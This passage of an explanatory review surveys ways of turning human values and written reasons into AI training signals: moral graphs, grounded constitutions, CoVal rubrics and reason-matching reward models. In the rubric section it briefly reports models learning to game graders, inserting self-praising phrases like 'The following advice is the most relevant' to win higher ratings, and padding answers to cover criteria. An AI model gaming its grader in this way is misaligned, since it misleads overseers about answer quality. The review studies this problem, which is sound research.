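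For example, three cards, A, B and D, share a context. One arrow runs from B to A, because participants judged A wiser than B, and another runs from A to D. A card's score is the share of time an imaginary reader moving among the cards would spend on it in the long run. At each step, the reader follows an arrow with probability 0.85 (the damping factor, assumed for this example) and otherwise jumps to one of the three cards at random. From D, which has no outgoing arrow, the reader always jumps.

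Jumps take the reader to all three cards equally often. If s is the share of visits that each card gets from jumps, then

score(B) = s

score(A) = s + 0.85 × score(B) = 1.85s

score(D) = s + 0.85 × score(A) ≈ 2.57s.

The scores must add up to 1, so s is about 0.18. This gives scores of about 0.18 for B, 0.34 for A and 0.47 for D. A and D each have one arrow pointing to them, but D scores higher because its arrow comes from a card that has support of its own.

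The effect can be large. If only A pointed to D, D would still come first with six cards pointing to A, and a seventh card would put A ahead. In this simple version, an arrow counts the same whether 60% or 95% of voters approved it.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023), which set out the design before the trial, justifies passing votes along in this way. Suppose Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser still. Alice has in effect called Betty wise on the matter, so it seems reasonable to count Alice's vote towards Carla's value as well. The institute proposed a setting for how far to follow such a chain. A low setting favours values that many people voted for directly, which is easier to defend as democratic. A higher setting can reach a value that few people thought of but others recognise as better once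 they see it.

### What the trial found

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited their 500 participants through Prolific, an online panel, to match the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. After merging, the graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows.

There are 3,570 ways to pair 85 cards, so arrows connect fewer than 3% of the pairs. Many of the unconnected pairs would be shifts in focus, which should have no arrow. The small number of votes per arrow is a bigger concern. If 500 people judged three stories each, they cast at most 1,500 votes, an average of no more than 15 per arrow. When 10 out of 15 people approve an arrow, the share of Americans who would approve it could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. Some of the arrows might well disappear or reverse in a second trial.

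The interview produced a values card for 97% of participants, so it rarely fails, even with people who start from a slogan. That figure doesn't show that the cards are accurate, and it presumably includes the woman who wanted hers restricted to Christians.

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented, choosing 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. How strongly they felt that the values expressed what they care about did not vary with how ideological their opening message was. They gave these ratings just after talking with an appreciative chatbot, and people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated affirming responses highly even when the affirmation did not help them. A stricter test would show participants their own card alongside a plausible one from someone else and ask them to pick theirs. One could also ask them again a month later.

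### A fair place in the graph

The best-known result is that 89% of participants accepted where their value ended up, but the paper's main account and an appendix describe the question differently. In the main account, participants saw their own card with two of its neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether their card's position was fair. The appendix reports that 89% of people whose value had been judged less wise endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, since a person can accept losing a fair vote without changing their mind.

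On the main interpretation, the figure shows that people tolerated being outvoted by other participants on a question they cared about. That tolerance matters for an AI system that has to serve people who disagree. But the figure doesn't show that they would approve of the system's behaviour. The Meaning Alignment Institute pointed out that participants had never used a model trained on the graph, and it expected satisfaction to fall once such a model did things some of them disliked.

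### Values that travel

A card that applied only to the prompt it came from would be of little use, so the researchers showed participants cards from their chosen scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants selected a card from their own scenario 38.2% of the times they saw one, and a card from the other two 38.3% of the time.

The cards behind this striking match were not a random sample. For each participant, the system took 12 of the most popular cards and 12 of the newest, and showed the six closest in theme to the participant's own value. A card about disciplining children would seldom appear beside the abortion question unless it fit. The result shows that some cards transfer to other scenarios, but the selection makes it hard to tell how many. General cards would also do well on such a test, so it can't establish that the cards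 are specific enough to guide a model.

### Recognising experience

Klingefjord and colleagues also wanted to know whether the process finds expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand. For the abortion scenario, they treated relevant life experience as a stand-in for expertise. They used a language model to search the interviews for participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. It found 60 such conversations, which had produced 20 distinct values. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations.

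As the researchers added more participants' arrows, this card rose in the PageRank order, but it fell slightly when they ranked cards by direct votes. This fits the idea that PageRank lets others recognise a value that comes from experience. However, this is only one card, chosen because it was common among the women in question, and most of their conversations produced something else. The researchers also assume that considering an abortion makes a person wiser about advising others on it, which is reasonable, but the data can't confirm it.

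### Compared with a public vote on principles

The researchers ran two further studies on Pol.is, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Pol.is highlights statements that win support from groups that otherwise vote differently. Anthropic had used it in 2023 for Collective Constitutional AI, a project to draw up a constitution from public input. In one study, the researchers repeated that exercise, asking participants to help pick rules for a chatbot. In the other, they asked how ChatGPT should answer the Christian girl, and started the voting with 25 opening messages from the moral graph interviews. Each study had 300 participants, again representative of the United States.

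People who went through the moral graph process gave higher ratings on every relevant question, including whether they trusted the process and whether their submissions expressed what they cared about. In the moral graph trial, 70.3% said they learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% that they gained respect for other participants.

The second Pol.is study is the fairer comparison because it used the same prompt, but one group spent a quarter of an hour with an attentive interviewer while the other voted on strangers' remarks. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore be due to the conversation itself rather than the cards it produced. All the ratings concern the process, and nobody compared the answers of a model trained on the graph with those of a model trained on the Pol.is principles.

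The institute also reported that Republicans and Democrats converged. Its database contained cases in which a Republican voted for one value, a Democrat voted for another, and both judged a third to be wiser than their own. These cases show that agreement across party lines is possible, but each requires only one Republican and one Democrat, so they do not show that the parties as a whole agree.

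### Chains and loops

PageRank assumes that judgements of wisdom carry over from one arrow to the next. In the example with three cards, nobody compared B with D. Alice may trust Betty because Betty's value clarified her own, but find that Carla's value balances it with a concern she doesn't share. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and call for more research, though they think it holds for at least one step, citing the 89% figure. But that figure comes from people judging their own card against its immediate neighbours, so it doesn't test a chain of two arrows. Showing B's supporters a story that leads straight from B to D would test such a chain directly.

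Majority votes can also produce loops. Suppose three equally large groups rank the values X, Y and Z from least to most wise. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two thirds of the participants judge Y wiser than X, two thirds judge Z wiser than Y, and two thirds judge X wiser than Z. The arrows form a loop and PageRank gives each card a score of one third, so no card wins. Under the stricter rules in the institute's report, an opposing third might count as a substantial minority, which would remove all three arrows.

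The trial produced one small loop, and the researchers ignored its arrows when they ranked the cards. The Meaning Alignment Institute had predicted that loops would be rare and would indicate a struggle for power, in which each group claims that its own value is wiser. It advised discarding the arrows in such cases and settling the matter another way, such as by a vote or with separate models for separate groups. However, as the example shows, honest disagreement can produce a loop. A struggle for power can also occur without one. If 90% of participants favour their own group's value over that of the other 10%, the arrow points towards the majority. Looking for loops to detect such struggles therefore works best when the rival groups are similar in size, although the institute also wanted to protect minorities.

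### Conflicts the process leaves open

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that most conflicts between values are illusory, because either one side is defending a slogan or the two values belong to different contexts. Where a conflict is real, participants may still find a third value that balances both. When they can't, the graph has no arrow between the two values, and the choice is left to the model's discretion. This happened about 4% of the time.

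The low rate of conflict partly results from the design. The interview sets aside the positions people disagree about most, and participants vote on what a model should consider, which is easier to agree on than what it should say. The woman in the transcript opposed abortion both before and after the interview. Her card was placed in a part of the graph about religion, where the winning value, "Faith-anchored personal growth", stresses the user's own relationship with their faith and personal conscience. Someone who believes that abortion is murder might regard that as a victory for the other side. The institute itself claims only that Republicans and Democrats agreed on values for responding to the question, while still disagreeing about abortion.

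Klingefjord and colleagues limited the trial to Americans because of cost, so it is unknown whether the process works in other countries. They mention Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates as places where it might work differently. Before the trial, the institute also worried that fluent English speakers, educated people and those used to introspection would get better cards. It later reported agreement across party, age and gender, but had not yet looked at income. The 97% completion rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether some people's cards captured their values better than others'.

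Participants described the values they themselves would follow in responding, but a good human response may not be a good model for software. Klingefjord and colleagues give therapy as a possible example, where the ideal role of an AI system may differ from that of a human therapist.

### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make values cards part of a wider programme for aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. They call for "thick models of value", structured representations that limit what can count as a value but leave open which values people should hold. They compare these limits to the way grammar constrains language.

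The paper mainly criticises the use of preferences, which don't show whether someone who puts a career before relationships is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. It also criticises lists of values in ordinary language, including constitutions, that don't specify what a value is. A thick model should do better by distinguishing values from fads, addictions and the effects of manipulation, representing shared norms and collective goods, and helping people apply their values in situations they haven't met before.

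Edelman and colleagues add that nobody can collect preferences sensibly without some theory of values, because there are infinitely many possible comparisons and someone has to decide which to ask about. To find out whether a person has integrity, a researcher might ask about telling the truth when it is unkind or keeping a promise under pressure, but choosing those questions already requires an idea of what integrity is. Dietrich and List's health-care example illustrates this too, since only well-chosen pairs of options revealed what motivated each person.

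The argument is good at identifying what a preference leaves out, but whether a values card reliably captures it is an empirical question. The paper presents resistance to distortion as a requirement for thick models, which is not evidence that values cards meet it. Edelman and colleagues include attentional policies among their examples of the approach, and they describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

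### Has anyone trained a model on a moral graph?

The 2024 paper sketches two ways to use the moral graph. In one, a system identifies the moral context at each point in a conversation and looks up the highest-ranking card for that context. People or a language model then score possible replies by how well they follow the card's attentional policies. In the other, the system writes a reply for each value that applies in a context and ranks the replies in the same order as the cards. That ranking provides comparison labels for a reward model, so this approach would use the ordinary training method.

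The paper also demonstrates the graph without training a model, by prompting GPT-4 to retrieve suitable cards and reason about them before replying. One of the authors talked to it as the parent of a child who didn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin, and the system switched to different cards as the conversation moved on. This shows that the graph can be searched for guidance on a subject outside the three prompts, but it is only an illustration because it was a single conversation with one of the system's designers.

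At that point Klingefjord and colleagues reported that they were training a model on a new, larger moral graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord had sought funding to generate synthetic data, train an open model, have crowd workers evaluate it and publish a paper. He named one risk, that a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected before it improved on existing methods. In his final report, he wrote that the money came from other sources, but he gave no results. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for training an open model as funded and in progress.

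In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released a related model, *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model further trained on synthetic conversations about harmful, heavy or exploratory questions. For each question, the institute used a chain of prompts to identify what was important to attend to in the user's situation and then generate a reply that took this into account. The trained model labels passages in its answers with the consideration, called an attentional policy, that supposedly inspired them. The institute asked 78 crowd workers to evaluate the model's responses and considered the results inconclusive.

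WiseLLama shows that developers can train a model on attentional policies, but a language model supplied those policies, so the result isn't evidence of whether interviewing people helps. To test that properly, developers would train one model on the participants' graph and an otherwise identical one on, say, the Pol.is principles, then have people judge the two without knowing which was which.

In *Model Integrity and Character* (February 2026), Klingefjord favours Anthropic's new constitution, a long description of the character its Claude models should have, over OpenAI's reliance on rules. The Meaning Alignment Institute's list of posts, which ends with that essay, includes no announcement of a model trained on the values of the 500 Americans.

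## How are written reasons turned into principles, rubrics and rewards?

Interviews like those behind the moral graph are elaborate, and developers more often have short reasons, such as comments on a choice, answers to a survey question or criteria for a good reply. To use thousands of these, developers have to condense them into something a program can apply to a new answer. Language models do most of the condensing, and some of what people wrote is lost.

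### From comments to a constitution

Inverse Constitutional AI, a method published in 2025, uses no stated reasons at all. A language model looks at comparison labels and guesses principles that could explain them. Software then groups similar guesses, picks one at random from each group, and keeps those that best predict the labels. As the nonsense-word example showed, such guesses can easily be wrong. In Grounded Constitutional AI, Bell and colleagues replace the guesses with principles drawn from the annotators' comments in HelpSteer2. They also add the general statements about AI that people wrote for PRISM. The method has four steps:

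1. A language model rewrites each comment as a general principle and splits each PRISM statement into separate principles.
2. Software represents the meaning of each principle as a list of numbers and groups principles whose numbers are similar.
3. A language model summarises the five principles nearest the centre of each group.
4. The system scores the summaries and keeps the best ones from each source.

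The first step already loses detail. In the case of the user who named no topic, the annotator called the longer reply, with its structured plan, slightly better. The language model turned this into "Provide a clear and detailed plan or outline to enhance helpfulness", along with a similar principle about structure. This drops the word "slightly" and the unusual situation, in which the model had nothing to explain yet. The omissions are deliberate, since a principle has to apply to other prompts, but the result sets a stronger requirement than the annotator did.

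The software uses different grouping methods for the two sources. For the comments, it merges principles only if their similarity exceeds a set level, so an unusual principle can remain in its own group. For PRISM, the method is designed to represent different groups of participants fairly, but on the assumption that each group should contain at least three statements, so a view held by only one or two people is not guaranteed its own group.

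To score a principle drawn from comments, a language model reads the labelled pairs and picks the answer that fits the principle better, or marks the principle as irrelevant to that pair. Then

score = correct predictions / (relevant cases + 9).

Suppose one principle is relevant to 300 pairs and predicts 210 of them correctly. It scores 210/(300 + 9), or 0.68. Another is relevant to only 10 pairs and predicts all of them correctly, but it scores 10/(10 + 9), or 0.53. Adding 9 to the denominator makes it harder for a principle to score well by getting a few pairs right by luck. It also lowers the score of a principle that warns about a rare danger, even if the warning is reliable.

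Scoring also makes the final choice of principles depend on the comparison labels, although the candidates come from the comments. If annotators tend to choose answers with lists, a principle that favours lists will score well even if hardly anyone gave lists as a reason.

The PRISM principles have no labels to check them against, so the system favours groups whose members are close in meaning, as a rough sign of consensus. Closeness does not measure support, so three people who write nearly the same sentence can outrank thirty who express a common concern in different ways. Bell and colleagues warn against reading either score as a vote, and say that the people affected should discuss and ratify a constitution before anyone uses it.

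In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) avoid the labels by testing criteria against further comments. A language model drafts a rubric from reviewers' comments on documents, uses it to predict what a reviewer would write about a passage, and revises the rubric when the prediction is wrong. In the main experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the predicted comments and graded them. Over nine tasks, the predictions averaged 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the revised one.

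However, the average overstates the gains on the two tasks with naturally occurring comments, where the revised rubric raised the score from 3.00 to 3.42 and from 7.98 to 8.71. The largest gain, from 1.18 to 7.43, came on a task where the researchers had constructed the comments from an existing rubric, which makes a rubric easier to recover from them.

### Good lists and good principles

Bell and colleagues took five principles from each source to make a grounded constitution of ten. For comparison, they ran Inverse Constitutional AI on the same labels to produce another ten. They showed both lists to 51 Americans, who preferred the grounded constitution by 41 to 10 for their own use and by 40 to 10 for governing AI in the United States. Participants also judged it more morally grounded, by 43 to 2 with 6 ties.

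Another 50 people judged principles from the two lists one at a time, and the advantage disappeared. Average personal agreement was 4.44 out of 5 for the grounded principles and 4.57 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Survey respondents rated how well each principle resists being distorted or co-opted. The principles guessed from labels scored slightly higher than the grounded principles (4.15 against 3.97), and the margin of error on the difference excludes zero. The same is true for fairness. With nine comparisons, a couple of such results could be due to chance, but the survey provides no evidence that people find the grounded principles harder to distort.

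Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts, and the list guessed from labels suggests why. It includes "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer", "Provide detailed informative content about the topic" and "Address the user's question comprehensively and clearly". Each is reasonable alone, but the three largely repeat one another, and nothing on the list mentions accuracy, fairness or harm. Readers are more likely to notice what is missing when they see both lists together.

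It is hard to tell how much the annotators' comments contributed to the result, because the comparison list drew on neither the comments nor the PRISM statements. Most of the evidence suggests that the PRISM statements contributed more. All 70 written explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the grounded constitution. Words related to fairness appear in 11.5% of PRISM statements but only 0.7% of HelpSteer2 comments, and words related to safety appear in 10.7% and 2.5%, respectively. Comments alone would probably have produced few principles on these subjects.

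Accuracy is a better candidate for something the comments contributed. It was the most common theme when people explained their personal preference, and about a quarter of the HelpSteer2 comments mention it, so the annotators had given a reason that the label-based method missed. Bell and colleagues did not test two other constitutions that would help settle the question, one built from comments alone and one from labels plus PRISM statements.

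They trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small language model, one on each constitution. For each of 2,000 provocative prompts, a model wrote an answer, criticised it using one randomly chosen principle and revised it. After training on the revisions, each copy wrote pairs of answers to further prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini judged which answer in each pair better fitted a random principle. These judgments supplied nearly 4,000 comparison labels for a last round of training, so people's written reasons were again turned into comparison labels, this time by an AI rater.

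The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and social bias. But when the researchers read the models' answers to 100 hostile prompts, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the answers from the model trained on the grounded constitution and 37% of those from the other. One would expect this if the difference came from principles about harm, since a list of style advice contains no instruction to look for harm.

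### Public reasons and company rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to use public input to revise the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking and rated ready-made criteria. They could also write their own criteria.

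To find out where the public disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers in the order the Spec seemed to require. The model's rankings matched those of participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the automated version, a model read the rankings and explanations, suggested changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought its own rankings closer to the participants'. In the manual version, a researcher read the material and suggested changes, and a model checked them against participants' explanations rather than their rankings. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to take account of indirect suicidal intent, which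 the automated version missed. But reading everything by hand is impractical for much larger groups.

Internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some changes, deferring others, and rejecting some on principle or as infeasible. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to participants, so it is unknown whether the people whose comments led to a change would recognise it as theirs. In the moral graph process, participants at least saw their own card and could correct it.

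### Scoring an answer against the crowd's criteria

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the criteria from the same study into a public data set. Participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt from −10 to +10, where a negative rating meant that the model should avoid what the criterion described. They could also add and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. Language models then removed unusable entries, such as "I like this", leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

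The full version, CoVal-full, keeps all of these criteria, including those that conflict. Each one that an answer satisfies contributes

mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

to the answer's score. The total is then divided by the highest achievable total.

One prompt in the data is about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The table shows three of that prompt's criteria, shortened, with invented ratings.

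| Criterion | Mean rating | Raters | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses evidence from real trials | +6 | 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Takes a one-sided stance | −3 | 16 | −3 × 2 = −6 |
| Explains how the idea arose | +10 | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 |

The best possible answer satisfies the two positive criteria and avoids the negative one, for a total of 22 points. An answer that uses evidence but takes sides gets 12 − 6 = 6 points, for a score of 6/22, or about 0.27. Without the one-sided stance, it would score 12/22, or about 0.55.

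The fourth root makes sixteen raters count only twice as much as one. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated +10 therefore contributes 10, while one that sixteen people rated +6 contributes 12. If weight rose in proportion to the number of raters, the second would contribute 96. The rule keeps an unusual concern from being heavily outweighed, but it also protects a careless or insincere entry that nobody else had a chance to rate.

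Averaging removes disagreement about a shared criterion from the score, although the disagreement remains visible in the published ratings. If eight people rate a criterion +8 and eight rate it −8, its mean is zero and it contributes nothing to the score, just like a criterion that everyone considers irrelevant.

### What the short version leaves out

CoVal-full has about 15 criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, CoVal-core, with at most four. A language model, with human review, rewrites every criterion so that satisfying it is good, merges redundant ones, and selects the most highly rated ones that are compatible with each other. An answer's score is the share of these criteria it satisfies. The criteria are not weighted by their ratings, so a strongly felt demand counts as much as a mild one.

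In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full version includes one criterion for a clear moral objection to discrimination and another for a neutral tone that doesn't scold the user. Both had positive average ratings, but neither is in CoVal-core. Under its four criteria, the model should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, point out the benefits of having women in leadership, and not encourage job advertisements for men only. Participants were divided over whether the model should condemn the manager's plan, but an answer gets the same CoVal-core score whether or not it condemns the plan.

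The same happens with a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while at least one wanted the answer to include Islamic context. CoVal-core includes neither demand.

Leaving out contradictory demands is reasonable if a single answer has to be able to meet the target. But someone who read only the short version would not know that people had disagreed. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views in their sample, which is partly why they published the full version.

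Even the short version lets a critic check whether a disputed criterion decided the result, which a comparison label does not. In one example, a parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One version of GPT-5 satisfied all four criteria and another satisfied two, partly because the second did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love. A critic who thinks that criterion imposes a norm on the family can delete it and recalculate. The scores become three out of three and two out of three, so the first answer still scores higher.

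### How well do the criteria predict preferences?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, a language model produced two rewrites of the answer that participants had originally ranked highest, one incorporating additional criteria and one aimed only at general improvement. Then 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, ranked the three answers.

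The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's average ranking, and the short version 76%. Agreement with the crowd can be higher because averaging removes individual differences. For example, if 65% of people preferred the same answer in every pair, a score that always identified the majority's choice would match the crowd every time but match individual choices only 65% of the time.

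The appendix reports lower agreement with the crowd on the original answers, at 61% for the full version and 58% for the short one. This is surprising because the criteria came from the same people who ranked those answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers are not directly comparable, since the originals covered a wider range of scores. But they also found that larger differences in score predict preferences better, so a wider range should have made the original answers easier to rank.

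Two other differences may explain the gap. The later test had more people available per prompt, which would make the average ranking steadier, and one of its answers was written to satisfy more of the criteria. The original four answers represented different views of how to respond, so the lower figures may be a better guide to how well the scores work when answers take different positions.

The short version predicts the crowd's ranking about as well as the full one, so dropping most of the criteria seems to do little harm. However, this test would not detect the loss of a minority view. If a small group's criteria never change the average ranking, a score that omits them can still appear accurate.

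### When the rubric becomes the target

Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a diagnostic tool. They warn that a model trained to maximise the score might learn to write long answers that cover the criteria superficially. In CoVal-full, an answer that satisfied every criterion would often be too long to be useful. A long rubric can favour length even if no rater likes long answers, whereas comparison labels can favour it because raters do.

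Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained models directly on rubrics. People wrote a separate rubric for each prompt, with about 10 criteria for general questions and 18 for scientific ones. A language model marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was

total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights.

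Criteria with negative weights reduced the reward when an answer met them.

A fixed rubric rewards only what its writer anticipated. In one example, the user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets full marks, but so does one that adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. Models can also learn to praise their own answers with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often lead the grading model to rate the advice as relevant.

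Rezaei and colleagues add criteria to the rubric during training. A language model compares answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and writes new criteria for them. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. Their mathematical argument assumes that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of criteria. The combined weight of the missing criteria then sets an upper limit on the error in each training step, so adding missing criteria lowers that limit. Comparisons help here by bringing out reasons that nobody thought to write down in advance, although a language model rather than a person supplies them.

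### Adding reasons to a reward model

Developers can also use written reasons to train a reward model without first turning them into a general list. Some reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing one. Developers usually reward such a model when its choice matches the human label, regardless of the critique. But with only two options, a guess is right half the time, so a correct choice is weak evidence that the critique was sound.

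*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with those people had written for HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2. Even strong models gave flawed critiques for 20% to 30% of their correct choices. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't sufficiently match the human one, so the figure may include some valid reasons that the annotator didn't mention.

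They then changed the reward so that a wrong choice earned nothing, a correct choice earned 1, and a correct choice whose critique matched the main human arguments earned a bonus. Accuracy was higher on all seven benchmarks than with the same training without the bonus. The paper reports averages of 0.648 with the bonus and 0.616 without it, but the seven scores it prints for the full method average 0.634, so the gain is closer to two percentage points than three.

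In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the matching stricter. They used GPT-5 to break each human explanation into separate reasons and counted how many of them a model found, allowing each of the model's reasons to match only one human reason. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert objected that one answer left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that the other lacked a required phrase. OpenAI's o3-mini and the larger o3 both chose the same winner as the expert, but o3 found three of the four reasons, while o3-mini found none and praised the winner's emojis and layout.

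For training, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied two numbers. The first was 1 if the choice matched the label and 0 otherwise. The second measured how many of the human reasons the model had found and how near the top of its list they were. If a person gave two reasons and the model's first and third reasons match them, all of the model's reasons are right as of the first match, and two out of three are right as of the second. The second number is the average of these proportions, (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If the matches were in second and third place, it would be (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58.

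They compared this with training on labels alone, using the same starting models and data. The table shows average accuracy on two benchmarks for two model sizes, and the share of human reasons recovered on two other sets of examples.

| | Before training | Labels only | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, smaller model | – | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy, larger model | – | 80.3% | 84.6% |
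| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

Training on labels alone made the critiques less like human ones. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Adding human reasons reversed this, although the improvement over the untrained model was small for creative writing, which had different annotators. The researchers then used the larger reward models to train language models. Training with the reward model that had learned from reasons led to better creative writing than training with the one that had not, scoring 69.1% against 62.0% on a benchmark. On difficult general prompts, the difference was about two points, within the margin of error.

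Two groups of researchers still needed labels to connect written reasons to a decision. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for matching human reasons, it gave verdicts that contradicted its own critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues got worse results when they also rewarded good critiques that ended in the wrong choice.

### Does it matter that people wrote the reasons?

Part of the benefit may come from having a model reason at all. *GRAM-R²* (2025), which used reasons written by a language model, reports 85.7% accuracy on one benchmark with reasoning and 80.4% without it. But reasoning alone cannot explain the whole gain in the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, where both versions wrote reasons before choosing and only one was rewarded for matching human reasons. Repeating the study with reasons from a strong language model in place of the human ones would show how much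 the human source adds.

There is some evidence that people notice things a model misses. Wang, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini whether critiques were correct. It was right in 49% of 49 cases on its own, and in 86% when it compared each critique's main points with those in a human critique. The sample is small, but the human critiques made the errors easier to find.

Written critiques are expensive, and most existing data sets contain only labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a model's critiques only where human critiques existed, and using labels alone elsewhere, did worse than using labels alone throughout. They had better results with a second model that learned from the human critiques to estimate the quality of the model's other critiques. *EnGRICH* (2026) similarly turns human critiques into reusable criteria, applies them to data with only labels, and reports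 consistent gains on seven benchmarks.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that training language models on written reasoning sometimes lowered their performance, depending on how difficult the task was. Their result concerns language models in general, not reward models.

These reward models also learn from a selection of people's reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues kept concrete points that someone could check against the answers and removed general subjective remarks. This makes matching more reliable, but it may exclude a comment that an answer feels cold, since that may be hard to tie to a particular phrase. For their creative-writing test, three people annotated each of 350 examples, and the researchers discarded those on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. The test therefore cannot show how well a model captures people's reasons when they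 differ over a piece of writing.

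## What does guided reflection change in people's answers?

The methods that turn written comments into rubrics and rewards take each comment as it stands, although it may be only the first reason that came to mind. A reflective interview first lets the writer reconsider that reason, in the hope that the revised answer comes closer to what they value.

### Answers that people build as they go

Psychologists who study preference construction argue that people have no ready-made preferences on unfamiliar questions and build them while answering, so the way a question is asked can affect the answer. In his 1991 article *Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?*, Baruch Fischhoff argues that people have settled answers mainly to questions they have had practice with, and work out the rest from more basic values.

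Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had already shown that two ways of asking can produce opposite answers. They offered people two bets, one with a high chance of winning a small sum and one with a low chance of winning a large sum. Many people chose the safer bet but, when they had to price both, asked more for the riskier one. They probably focused more on the odds when choosing and more on the size of the prize when pricing. It is hard to say which answer reveals a person's real preference.

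The philosopher John Rawls offered a standard for such cases in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are calm and confident and have nothing to gain. A person compares these judgements with general principles and revises one or the other where they conflict. For example, someone may believe that hospitals should always treat the longest-waiting patient first, but also that a newcomer who is about to die should get the next kidney. That person has to change one of the two beliefs. When the person's principles and judgements fit together, they have reached reflective equilibrium. Rawls also wanted people to consider rival principles, which might lead them to reject the ones they began with.

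However, if people construct their preferences, two honest interviewers could lead the same person to different equilibria. Distortion would also be harder to measure, because an evaluator would have to specify which course of reflection to use as the standard.

### A chatbot that asks about respect

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system for people who are still working out their preferences. Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA) makes a separate reward model for each user. In the main example, a computer-controlled character moves around a grid divided into four orchards, one of which it owns. It earns rewards for picking apples, and the user wants it to behave respectfully towards the other owners. The process has five steps:

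1. Software sorts recordings of the character's behaviour into clusters of similar ones. The user sees the recording nearest the centre of each cluster, so a handful of examples covers a wide range of behaviour.
2. The user writes whether the character acted respectfully in each recording, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features the user is judging by and suggests others. It might guess that the character should stay in its own orchard, and ask whether picking up garbage or stealing apples also matters. The user explains which of these features count.
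4. If the exchange has changed the user's mind, they can go back and judge the first recordings again.
5. A language model uses the whole conversation to predict how the user would judge a second set of recordings. The system asks about the one where the prediction is least certain, adds the answer to the conversation, and repeats this until no prediction is too uncertain.

The system measures uncertainty as

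1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|.

If the model gives the two labels probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for one recording, its uncertainty is 0.1. If the probabilities for another are 0.55 and 0.45, its uncertainty is 0.9, so the user sees the second recording. The language model serves as the final reward model without further training. It reads the conversation along with a new recording and picks the more probable label.

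### Students, apples and driving dilemmas

Blair and colleagues ran two studies at the University of Waterloo in Canada. In one, 21 people taught the system what "respectful" meant to them. In the other, 9 different people judged driving dilemmas in which a car had to stay on course or swerve, with each choice harming different people or animals. Participants in both studies talked to the system, going through each loop at most once, and then labelled 50 new cases. The researchers tested predictions on 20 of these.

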